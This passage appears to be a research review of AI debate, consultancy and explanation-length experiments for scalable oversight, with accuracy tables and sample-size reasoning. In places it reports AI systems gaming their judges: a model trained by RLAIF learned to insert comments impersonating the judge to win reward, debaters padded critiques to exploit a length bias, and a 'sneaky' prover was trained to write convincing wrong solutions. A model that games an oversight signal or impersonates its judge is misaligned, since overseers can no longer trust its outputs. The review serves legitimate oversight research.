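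Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of average rounds (2.7 to 4.0). The difference in the amount of text was probably much smaller. Debaters together wrote about 1,320 characters per round and consultants about 1,000, so multiplying by the average number of rounds gives roughly 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy.

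In the table, the sessions with the fewest rounds have the highest accuracy, but this doesn't mean that extra rounds made judges less accurate. Judges decided when to stop, so difficult questions and evasive experts would both have led to longer sessions. The four types of session also differed in who was arguing and whether anyone replied.

The scoring rule shows what judges had to gain by continuing. If p is the probability that a judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue, then

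score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who is 90% sure, and right to be 90% sure, can expect a score of −0.47 before the penalty. At 95%, the expected score is −0.29. That increase of 0.18 points is more than the penalty for three extra rounds. But a judge who feels 99% sure can expect to gain at most 0.08 points, so even a round that settled the question would barely be worth the penalty.

Overconfidence can make judges stop too soon. In debates between humans, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. Judges had stopped after one round in 25% of the debates they got wrong. In another 8%, they had changed their minds and stopped before the debaters could respond to their new reasoning.

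These percentages come from a small number of cases. An error rate of 16% in 154 debates means about 25 wrong verdicts. In about six of those, the judge stopped after one round, and in two, the judge stopped right after changing their mind. The error analysis also covers only wrong verdicts, so it can't show whether stopping early makes judges less accurate. That would require knowing how often judges also stopped early in debates they got right. For example, if 26 of the roughly 130 correct debates had also ended after one round, judges who stopped that early would have been right in 26 out of 32 debates, or 81%, which is close to the overall 84%.

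There is still good reason to expect a second round to help, because the two sides wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, so a judge who stopped after one round had read no replies. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the opening statements and after any change of mind. But an extra round would not fix every error. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used important evidence well, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest debater made.

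### Comparisons with a fixed length

Three later experiments fixed the number of rounds at three, which prevents judges from stopping early. All of them used AI debaters.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also kept the amount of text about equal. Each debater could write 150 words per round and a consultant 300, for a maximum of 900 words in either procedure. Judges answered QuALITY-HARD questions without access to the stories, making 953 judgments in the test phase. They were again 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, so debate's advantage doesn't depend on giving the judge more to read.

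In some of these debates, judges could comment or ask questions after each round, but they were no more accurate than judges who only read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. The debaters may have been the limiting factor, since wrong verdicts most often came from a weak case for the right answer, usually one with badly chosen quotations.

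In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), half of the 68 judges already held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were already sceptical. They judged the truth of specific claims, such as that cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments under five procedures. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and each participant judged only one session. The debaters ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. Unlike in the other two experiments, they had no source text to quote and relied on the model's existing knowledge.

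| Study | Accuracy before and after debate (%) | Accuracy before and after consultancy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60 → 88 | 60 → 78 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

The 60% in Khan and colleagues' experiment is a separate baseline from people who saw only the question and the two answers. In the other two experiments, the same people judged before and after the debate. All three experiments compare only no rounds with three rounds, so they can show that debate helps but not whether the first round or the third is responsible.

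The gain was by far the largest in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where judges started with no opinion and debaters could show verified quotations from a text that contained the answer. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. The experiments also differ in their topics, judges and AI models, so we can't attribute the larger gain to the quotations alone.

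Average accuracy changed little after consultancy in the COVID-19 experiment because two large, opposite effects nearly cancelled. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for sessions in which the consultant argued for the right answer and for the wrong one, which were about equally common. Combining their figures shows that, after three rounds of one-sided argument, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. An evaluator who looked only at the average could miss that judges ended up accepting 63% of the wrong answers that consultants defended.

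Consultancy hurt judges with mainstream views the most. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely in debates, although they were still overconfident.

The gain Carro and colleagues found is harder to interpret. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50% accuracy, but the debate group started at 41.3%. If the debate had merely confused people into guessing, accuracy would have risen by almost 9 points. The published percentages match a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's final score, which matches 39 out of 80.

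Other groups in the same study provide some support. People who read a debate improved from 52% to 63% accuracy, though this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They then discussed the question in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, and accuracy stayed at about 62%. These three measurements of the same people resemble a plateau. But discussion among people who have read the same transcript adds opinions and little new evidence, so this result doesn't show what a fourth round of debate would have done.

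### Giving one side a longer case

In all these debates, the two sides had equal space. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side presents more. They built AI debates about four short detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side had three turns. The 369 participants each judged one debate, following a schedule the researchers had set in advance.

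In some debates, one side gave an extra supporting reason in its argument and another in its rebuttal. This moved verdicts towards that side by 11.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 22.3). The shift is not statistically significant on its own, because only 72 people judged these debates and another 72 judged the unaltered ones. The researchers also tested technical jargon, faulty reasoning and repeated appeals to an opening point. Across all four changes, verdicts moved towards the altered side by 8.6 points (interval from 2.9 to 14.2), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

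The longer case sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect, so it raised accuracy in some debates and lowered it in others. Experimenters who want to measure the effect of the amount of evidence therefore have to lengthen both sides' cases together. If an AI system could gain 11 points just by writing more, training it to win debates would reward length regardless of truth.

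Two features of the design make the 11 points hard to apply elsewhere. The change that Liu and colleagues call "verbosity" added relevant reasons as well as words, and a sensible judge should give relevant reasons some weight. They also kept an altered debate only if at least one of six AI models changed its verdict towards the altered side and none moved the other way. Longer cases not selected this way might have a smaller effect.

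Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference could be because the first two stories were easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% depending on the story.

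### Judges who saw only one step

Dividing an argument among several judges also limits how much each person reads. In *factored evaluation*, each judge checks one step without seeing the rest, and a fixed rule combines their answers. People have to check every step because there is no opponent to single one out, as there is in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proofs about debate query complexity.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, then built the best case for it. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Judges saw the material at one of three depths. At depth 0 they saw only the claim. At depth 1 they also saw supporting and opposing quotations. At depth 2 the argument ran through subclaims in an average of 4.2 steps, and each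 judge saw one step. A claim was accepted only if every step looked valid.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69 |

The claims were nearly the same at every depth, so their difficulty can't explain the rise. But the rise from depth 1 to depth 2 is about one extra correct verdict, and Ought concluded that the results don't show whether the two depths differ.

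The results also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judgments. At least four people rated the probability that each step was valid, and the step passed if a given percentile of those ratings reached a threshold. The researchers chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth after seeing the data, which probably makes the figures in the table too favourable. With three other combinations of settings, accuracy at depth 2 was 67%, 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

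Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and when every step must pass, one mistaken judgment can cause a true claim to be rejected. This probably contributed to the imbalance at depth 2, where 14 of the 24 true claims were rejected but only one false claim was accepted.

Some errors occurred because the quotations were too short. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Other parts of the review made their age clear, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but the opposing expert could not fit this into a short quotation. Ought found that 200 characters were sometimes too few to correct a misleading impression when 300 would have been enough. In other cases the necessary context was spread over a review of up to 5,000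 characters. For claims like these, accuracy might stay low until the judge has enough context and then rise sharply, but Ought didn't vary the length of quotations to test this.

### What is known about the number of rounds

The direct evidence on whether extra rounds help human judges is the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, which found no gain from a second turn when judges could consult the story. None of these studies compared different numbers of rounds, assigned at random, with the story hidden. With AI models as judges, Khan and colleagues tried one to six rounds, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared one, two and three turns.

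The experiments suggest where gains in human accuracy might speed up or slow down. The second round contains the first replies, so it could improve accuracy more than the opening statements did, particularly if the openings are equally convincing. Later rounds could add less once the debaters have shown their best quotations. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human debaters almost never repeated a quotation, but 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Accuracy might therefore level off sooner with weak debaters than with good ones.

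Testing this would take a large experiment. According to the sample-size formula from List and colleagues, detecting a rise in accuracy from 84% to 88% takes about 1,180 independent judgments for each number of rounds. Comparing one, two, three and five rounds would therefore take about 4,700 judgments, while the main tests by Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro, Liu and their colleagues produced about 3,100 in total. Comparing only one round with two would take about 2,400 and would show whether judges lose accuracy by stopping after the opening statements.

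## Experiments with language models as judges of debates

Comparing debates with different numbers of rounds would take thousands of human judgments, but using a language model as the judge is much cheaper. To save money and time, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models instead of people as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their experiments took about five million model calls.

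Researchers can also have a model judge the same question after one round, two rounds and so on. The model doesn't tire, and its earlier verdicts don't influence later ones unless a researcher supplies them. Most of the evidence on the number of rounds therefore comes from model judges.

### One to six rounds

Khan and colleagues tested the widest range of debate lengths, up to six rounds. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated 400 questions from the QuALITY reading test before judges who could not see the stories. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate throughout, but the best results came after one or two rounds. With 400 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small rise or fall.

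Khan and colleagues infer that the side defending the wrong answer became more persuasive as the debate went on. They expect the decline would be smaller if the honest debater chose better quotations, which would also have helped their human judges. But when GPT-4-Turbo rated candidate arguments during the debates, its ratings fell from round to round for the wrong side and rose for the right side. Their explanation may therefore apply only to weaker judges.

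Debaters aimed for 100 words per turn, so six rounds came to about 1,200 words, far less than GPT-3.5-Turbo could process at once. The decline still looks like overload, and Khan and colleagues think weaker judges could not reason well about a longer exchange. If that is the cause, rather than misleading arguments in the later rounds, more reasoning about the same transcript should help. Kenton and colleagues asked judges of their own debates to reason step by step before answering, which made no difference to accuracy or lowered it. They suggest that weak judges ignored better reasoning from the debaters when reasoning this way.

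In consultancy, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. A model questioned the consultant after each argument, and consultants became less persuasive over time whether they were right or wrong. Khan and colleagues suggest that the judge deferred less to the consultant after more questions. In a debate, the opponent already challenges the answer, so extra rounds may improve accuracy less.

The reading test may also favour short debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the opening statements are enough to settle its questions, because each side can quote its best passage immediately. In a separate test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also saw their arguments. If the arguments mostly help the wrong side, more rounds are unlikely to improve accuracy.

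Kenton and colleagues compared one round with three on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. They found no significant difference in either debate or consultancy. Testing only two numbers of rounds isn't enough to determine the shape of a curve, and accuracy could have peaked at two rounds. The test could also have missed moderate differences. Each task had 128 questions, so the three tasks with a hidden text had 384 in total. That is enough to detect a rise of about 8 points from 75%, according to the sample-size formula from List and colleagues, if the judgments are independent.

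### Which judges can use another turn

A judge may fail to benefit from a debate because it can't follow the arguments. The weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tested, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than answering alone. They also examined 12 logic questions that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge itself had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Another round would have given this judge more chances to notice the flaw, but little new evidence.

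*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges that could see the whole problem. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairs of models, judges did better with a critic than with consultancy, and their rate of false acceptance fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

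Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that benefited, verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94–99% of the time. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap on programming problems, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

In the pairs where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge checked what the critic said. In the other pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. Without a critic, one of these judges checked the solution itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, compared with only 16–31% when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows how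 extra evidence can replace a judge's own work instead of adding to it.

Rebuttals did affect the results in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, where judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and measured how often the solution a judge preferred out of ten was correct. Adding a critique generally raised this rate. Adding a rebuttal raised it further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

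The main comparison used only 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment draws no broad conclusions from it. The method is also expensive, at about 52,500 model calls and $500 per problem, because each solution needed 50 critiques and each critique needed 20 rebuttals. A fourth turn would multiply the number of calls again.

### Extra turns while the debaters are learning

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge's verdicts are the reward that trains another model. That model can learn to "hack" the reward by writing wrong answers that the judge accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares three procedures for training a model on mathematics problems:

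- With one turn, Alice submits a solution, and her reward is the share of eight verdicts that accept it.
- With two turns, Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides. His reward is the share of verdicts that reject it.
- With three turns, Alice also replies to Bob.

The same model plays Alice and Bob and learns from both roles, while the judge is a smaller model that doesn't change.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let a and b be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and c and d the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. Then

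MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 70 of these and 15 of the 25 wrong ones is 80% accurate and has an MCC of 0.40. If it later accepts all 75 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 76%, but its MCC drops to 0.17. The MCC better reflects the judge's declining ability to catch errors, since it now rejects only 1 of the 25 wrong solutions, down from 10.

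With one turn, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. A second turn kept it stable for much longer, but a third gave no further advantage in preliminary experiments. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the MCC declined less with two turns than with one, and less still with three. Three turns with the weakened judge led to solutions nearly as accurate as two turns with the ordinary judge.

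These results don't give an accuracy curve for a fixed set of outputs, because the solutions change during training. With one turn, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. She did not learn to do this in debates with the ordinary judge. The judge may therefore have been more reliable partly because it faced fewer tricks, even if a critique would have made little difference to its verdict on a given solution. This could also explain why a rebuttal is useful in training but, as Elasky and colleagues found, hardly changes verdicts on existing answers.

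Slower learning may account for some of the difference between one turn and two. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, so reward hacking would probably have taken more training steps even if Bob's critiques had been useless. But slower learning doesn't so easily explain why debate also reached a higher peak, with 74.7% of solutions correct compared with 72.6%.

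The weakened judge benefited from extra turns, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate with extra rounds. The weakened judge was a newer model with little room to reason, but it could see the whole solution. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to compare claims about a story it could not read. An extra turn may help a limited judge if it points to something the judge can check, and may hurt if it only adds another claim to believe or reject.

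### Longer arguments and longer outputs

Adding rounds also adds words, and model judges often favour the side that writes more. In a tournament run by Khan and colleagues, debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters with longer arguments won more often. They call this a bias, although longer arguments can also contain more evidence. The tournament ratings measure who won, so they don't show how length affected the judge's accuracy.

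Human judges may cope better than language models when both sides write longer arguments. In a preliminary experiment by Khan and colleagues, people read debates with arguments of either 80–110 or 300–350 words. Their accuracy on debates stayed between 86% and 92% across the whole series of experiments, so tripling the length probably made little difference.

In training, debaters can learn to exploit a judge's preference for length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that without a word limit, the critiques by one debater, Bob, grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The best length for a critique may therefore depend on whether its author has trained against the judge.

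Judges may have to assess outputs much longer than these debates. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens (words or parts of words). They divided each of six datasets into four equal groups by length and measured how often four model judges agreed with the reference judgments.

| Type of output | Accuracy from the shortest to the longest group |
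|---|---|
| Research reports with their original formatting | Generally falls |
| Scientific surveys | Generally falls |
| Long chains of reasoning | Generally falls |
| Research reports in plain text | Highest around the second group |
| Creative writing | No decline, and a rise for some judges |
| Medical reviews | No consistent pattern |

The lengths were not assigned at random. Longer outputs may cover harder topics or come from different models, so the declines don't prove that length made the judges less accurate. The groups are also small. The medical dataset has 180 pairs of reviews, or 45 per group, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. All four judges showed the peak for plain-text reports, but they read the same reports, so a few unusual ones could have affected all four results.

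A longer output also gives the judge more to check, since a research report twice as long may contain twice as many claims. An extra round of debate, by contrast, adds evidence about the same answer. Lower accuracy on longer reports therefore doesn't imply that judges would do worse with more evidence about a short report.

Chen and colleagues tested that question more directly by giving judges extra material about the same outputs. On the five datasets with suitable references, average accuracy across eight judge configurations was 53% with no extra material, 55% with a list of criteria, and 59% with a reference such as a model answer or an expert's report. Giving judges both didn't help further on average, with accuracy at 58%. The gain from references was largest for long chains of reasoning, where accuracy rose from 55% to 82%. Judges there only had to decide whether the final answer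 was correct, and the reference made that much easier.

### How far the results apply to people

Some findings are similar for people and models. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, both human judges and GPT-4-Turbo were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The difference was 10 percentage points for humans and about 22 for GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy. The model result would therefore have been a poor guide to the size of the effect in people.

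The main reason for caution comes from an experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which people became more accurate after three turns of debate but most model judges did not. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after debate. For the last column, the researchers told half of the judges to hold a true general view of the topic and half to hold a false one.

| Judge | No assigned view | Assigned view |
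|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant: the rise for GPT-5.2 without an assigned view, and the rises for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with an assigned view. Among smaller models with no assigned view, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell with debate from 72% to 48%, which is no better than guessing.

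The contrast with people is not clear-cut. Without an assigned view, the models in the table already answered most questions correctly and had little room to improve, whereas the human group started at 41%. Assigning views brought the models' starting accuracy closer to that of people, but it could also make them less responsive to the debate. When the instructions gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false view, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% afterwards. It may have been following its instructions rather than holding on to a sincere belief, as a person might. The human improvement is also uncertain, because the group ended only slightly above chance.

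People and models also seem to find different debaters persuasive. Khan and colleagues selected two debaters that model judges had rated very differently, and human judges were about equally accurate with both. Letting the judge ask questions during a debate lowered accuracy for models but made no difference for people.

Because of these differences, the best number of rounds for a model may not be the best for human judges. People may forget early arguments or get tired, which would make long debates harder for them than for a model. But they may also understand a rebuttal that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not use, so a third or fourth round could help them. Carro and colleagues' debates can't settle this because they all had three turns. When Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their human judges, 44% said more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first.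 But Klein and O'Brien found that people tend to overestimate how much evidence they will use.

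## Experiments on the length and detail of AI explanations

AI systems' explanations of their answers range from a sentence to several pages, but few experiments have varied the length and measured how well people then judged the answers. Two experiments compared three lengths. In one, people caught the most errors with medium-length explanations. In the other, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

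### A peak at medium length

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Twenty-four professionals judged 15 GPT-5 answers to questions based on a well-known test of critical thinking. One question asked whether a short statement about free speech depended on a certain assumption. Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion in 42 to 150 words. Eight answers were right and seven were wrong. The researchers then sorted the answers into three groups by length. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct judgments, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

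| AI's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 24.5 (12.7–42.2) | 54.2 (36.2–71.3) | 30.7 (16.9–49.1) |
| Right | 71.5 (53.3–84.7) | 81.1 (72.2–87.6) | 79.5 (54.2–92.7) |

With short answers, people rejected 24.5% of the wrong ones and 28.5% of the right ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′) was about −0.1 for short answers, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones.

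The experiment is too small to establish overload, although the results look like the rise and fall that overload would produce. With seven wrong answers split among three groups, at least one group had no more than two, so a single unusually easy or hard question could have created the peak. The intervals are also wide. A rough calculation from them suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the gap between medium and short answers (p ≈ 0.02) but could plausibly explain the gap between medium and long answers (p ≈ 0.07).

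The answer lengths weren't randomly assigned. Each question had one answer of one length, so the medium-length answers may have belonged to easier questions. Friedman and colleagues let each question have its own baseline accuracy in their statistical model, which helps reflect this uncertainty but can't show how people would have judged the same question with a longer answer.

The best length may also depend on the kind of error. In the wrong answers, the researchers had changed only the conclusion, so people could catch an error by noticing that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning. Some wrote that the answer seemed to switch at the end. A very short analysis might make such a contradiction hard to see. The best length could have been different for mistakes in the middle of the reasoning.

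A better experiment would use a short, a medium and a long version of every answer and assign them at random. According to the sample-size formula from List and colleagues, about 70 independent judgments of wrong answers per length would be enough to distinguish 54% from 31%. Friedman and colleagues had an average of 56 per length, which is fairly close to 70, so they mainly needed more different questions.

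### More confidence without better judgment

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of the explanation for the same question. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice academic questions or general trivia.

The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence, in about 9 words. The short version added a brief reason, for a median of 24 to 34 words depending on the model. The long version had a median of 64 to 115 words. No one saw the same question twice, and across the group each question appeared about equally often at each length.

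People's confidence in the answers rose with each increase in the length of the explanations. Steyvers and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.57 for the shortest explanations and 0.54 for the longest. The data were about four times as likely if length made no difference to AUC as if it did.

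The participants probably couldn't use the extra words because they knew too little about the subjects to check the added claims. With GPT-3.5's help, they answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while GPT-3.5 itself got 52% right. When people overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

A few words could still help if they were informative. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues selected the judgments where the explanation's wording, such as "I am not sure", happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than they did with the models' default explanations.

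The difference between the two experiments could therefore be due to their tasks. Friedman and colleagues used logic questions that a reader could work out from the page, so a fuller analysis might help up to a point. Most questions in the other experiment required knowledge that the reader lacked.

### Earlier experiments on complexity

Before language models became common, researchers studied simpler explanations, such as sets of rules, whose size they could control exactly. Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, and Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied the size and complexity of such rules. People checked, for example, whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Greater complexity mainly slowed them down, and new concepts did so more than repeated terms.

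In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed people apartment prices predicted by models that used either two or eight features. About 3,800 people took part across several experiments. Those who could see how a two-feature model worked were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at spotting its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them. In *How level of explanation detail affects human performance in interpretable intelligent systems*, Linder and colleagues (2021) varied the detail of explanations from a fact-checking system. More detail helped people understand the system but took more of their time and attention.

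These experiments show that understanding a system and catching its mistakes are different skills. A person can understand every rule in an explanation and still not know whether the rules give the right answer. The experiment that compared two features with eight tested no other amounts.

### When an explanation is worth checking

*Explanations* can reduce over-reliance if they make checking cheap enough, according to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In a simple version of this account, let w be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that a check leads the person to the right answer when it is, and G the value of getting the answer right. Checking is then worthwhile if its cost, C, satisfies

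C < w × d × G

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, checking always leads to the right answer, and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth up to 10 cents of effort. If an explanation reduces the effort of checking from 30 cents to 15, a sensible person still accepts the answer unchecked. If it reduces the effort to 8 cents, that person starts checking. The account predicts a threshold for each person, but the average across people would look smoother because they differ in how tiresome they find checking.

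A longer explanation can make an AI output faster or slower to check. It can save the reader from working out a skipped step, but the extra text takes time to read. Suppose checking takes 60 seconds with a 40-word explanation, 30 seconds with 80 words and 50 seconds with 150 words. Someone willing to spend 40 seconds would check the output only if it came with the 80-word explanation. This could produce the peak that Friedman and colleagues found, but they didn't measure reading time, so we can't tell from their results whether it did.

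Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80% of the time. In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half saw only the suggested exit. The other half also saw a highlighted path to it, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The path clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes. The estimated reductions, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, were 0.2 for the smallest mazes, 0.9 for the medium ones and 1.7 for the largest. These estimates fit a gradual increase as well as they fit a threshold. The study also varied the difficulty of the maze rather than the amount of explanation, so it supports the idea that people weigh effort against benefits more than it supports a particular curve.

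A second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze themselves. Over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation. Two explanations can therefore describe the same path but differ greatly in how much they help, so word count alone is not an adequate measure of evidence.

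In a small follow-up with the largest mazes, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only three wrong suggestions, making 45 judgments in total. In another study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. With the 1-cent bonus, checking is worth only about a fifth of a cent under the formula.

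Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A path through a maze does this, and so does a passage from a trusted source that states the answer to a factual question. Highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review fake does not let the reader check whether the review is fake.

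Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's output and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanation allowed verification | Better together | Unclear whether the explanation helped | Not better together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, people also outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The other cases split sharply, but Fok and Weld sorted them themselves, after the studies' results were public. They also describe verifiability as a spectrum, but their column records only yes or no. A partly verifiable explanation might help a little, in which case accuracy would rise gradually.

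The time people spend checking a claim is a poor measure of how hard it is to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the correlation between the time people spent checking factual claims and their accuracy was only 0.10. However, people chose how long to spend and may have spent longest on the hardest claims.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

If the effort of checking matters most, developers could train AI systems to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy was high, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate.

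Their alternative uses a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, which judges them. Training repeats two steps:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover gets instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that do so.

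The sneaky solutions train the verifier to catch subtle errors, so the helpful prover can't succeed just by sounding convincing. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones, whose flaws became harder to see, less accurately.

This shows that accuracy can change while the judge's time stays short. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The problems were also simple enough to have known answers, which the training used. The researchers did not vary length separately from other features of the writing, so the experiment can't show whether the easier solutions were easier because they were longer, shorter or better organised.

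### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write a long *reasoning trace* before they answer. A judge could see the answer alone, a summary of the trace or the whole trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared these three options and two others, and randomly assigned 25 people to each. The participants had finished high school, but the problems came from a difficult Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry, so most of them couldn't solve the problems unaided.

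Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones from DeepSeek R1, a model with a visible reasoning trace. The "one-sided explanation" in the table was an argument that the answer was right. The last column gives d′, calculated from the acceptance rates.

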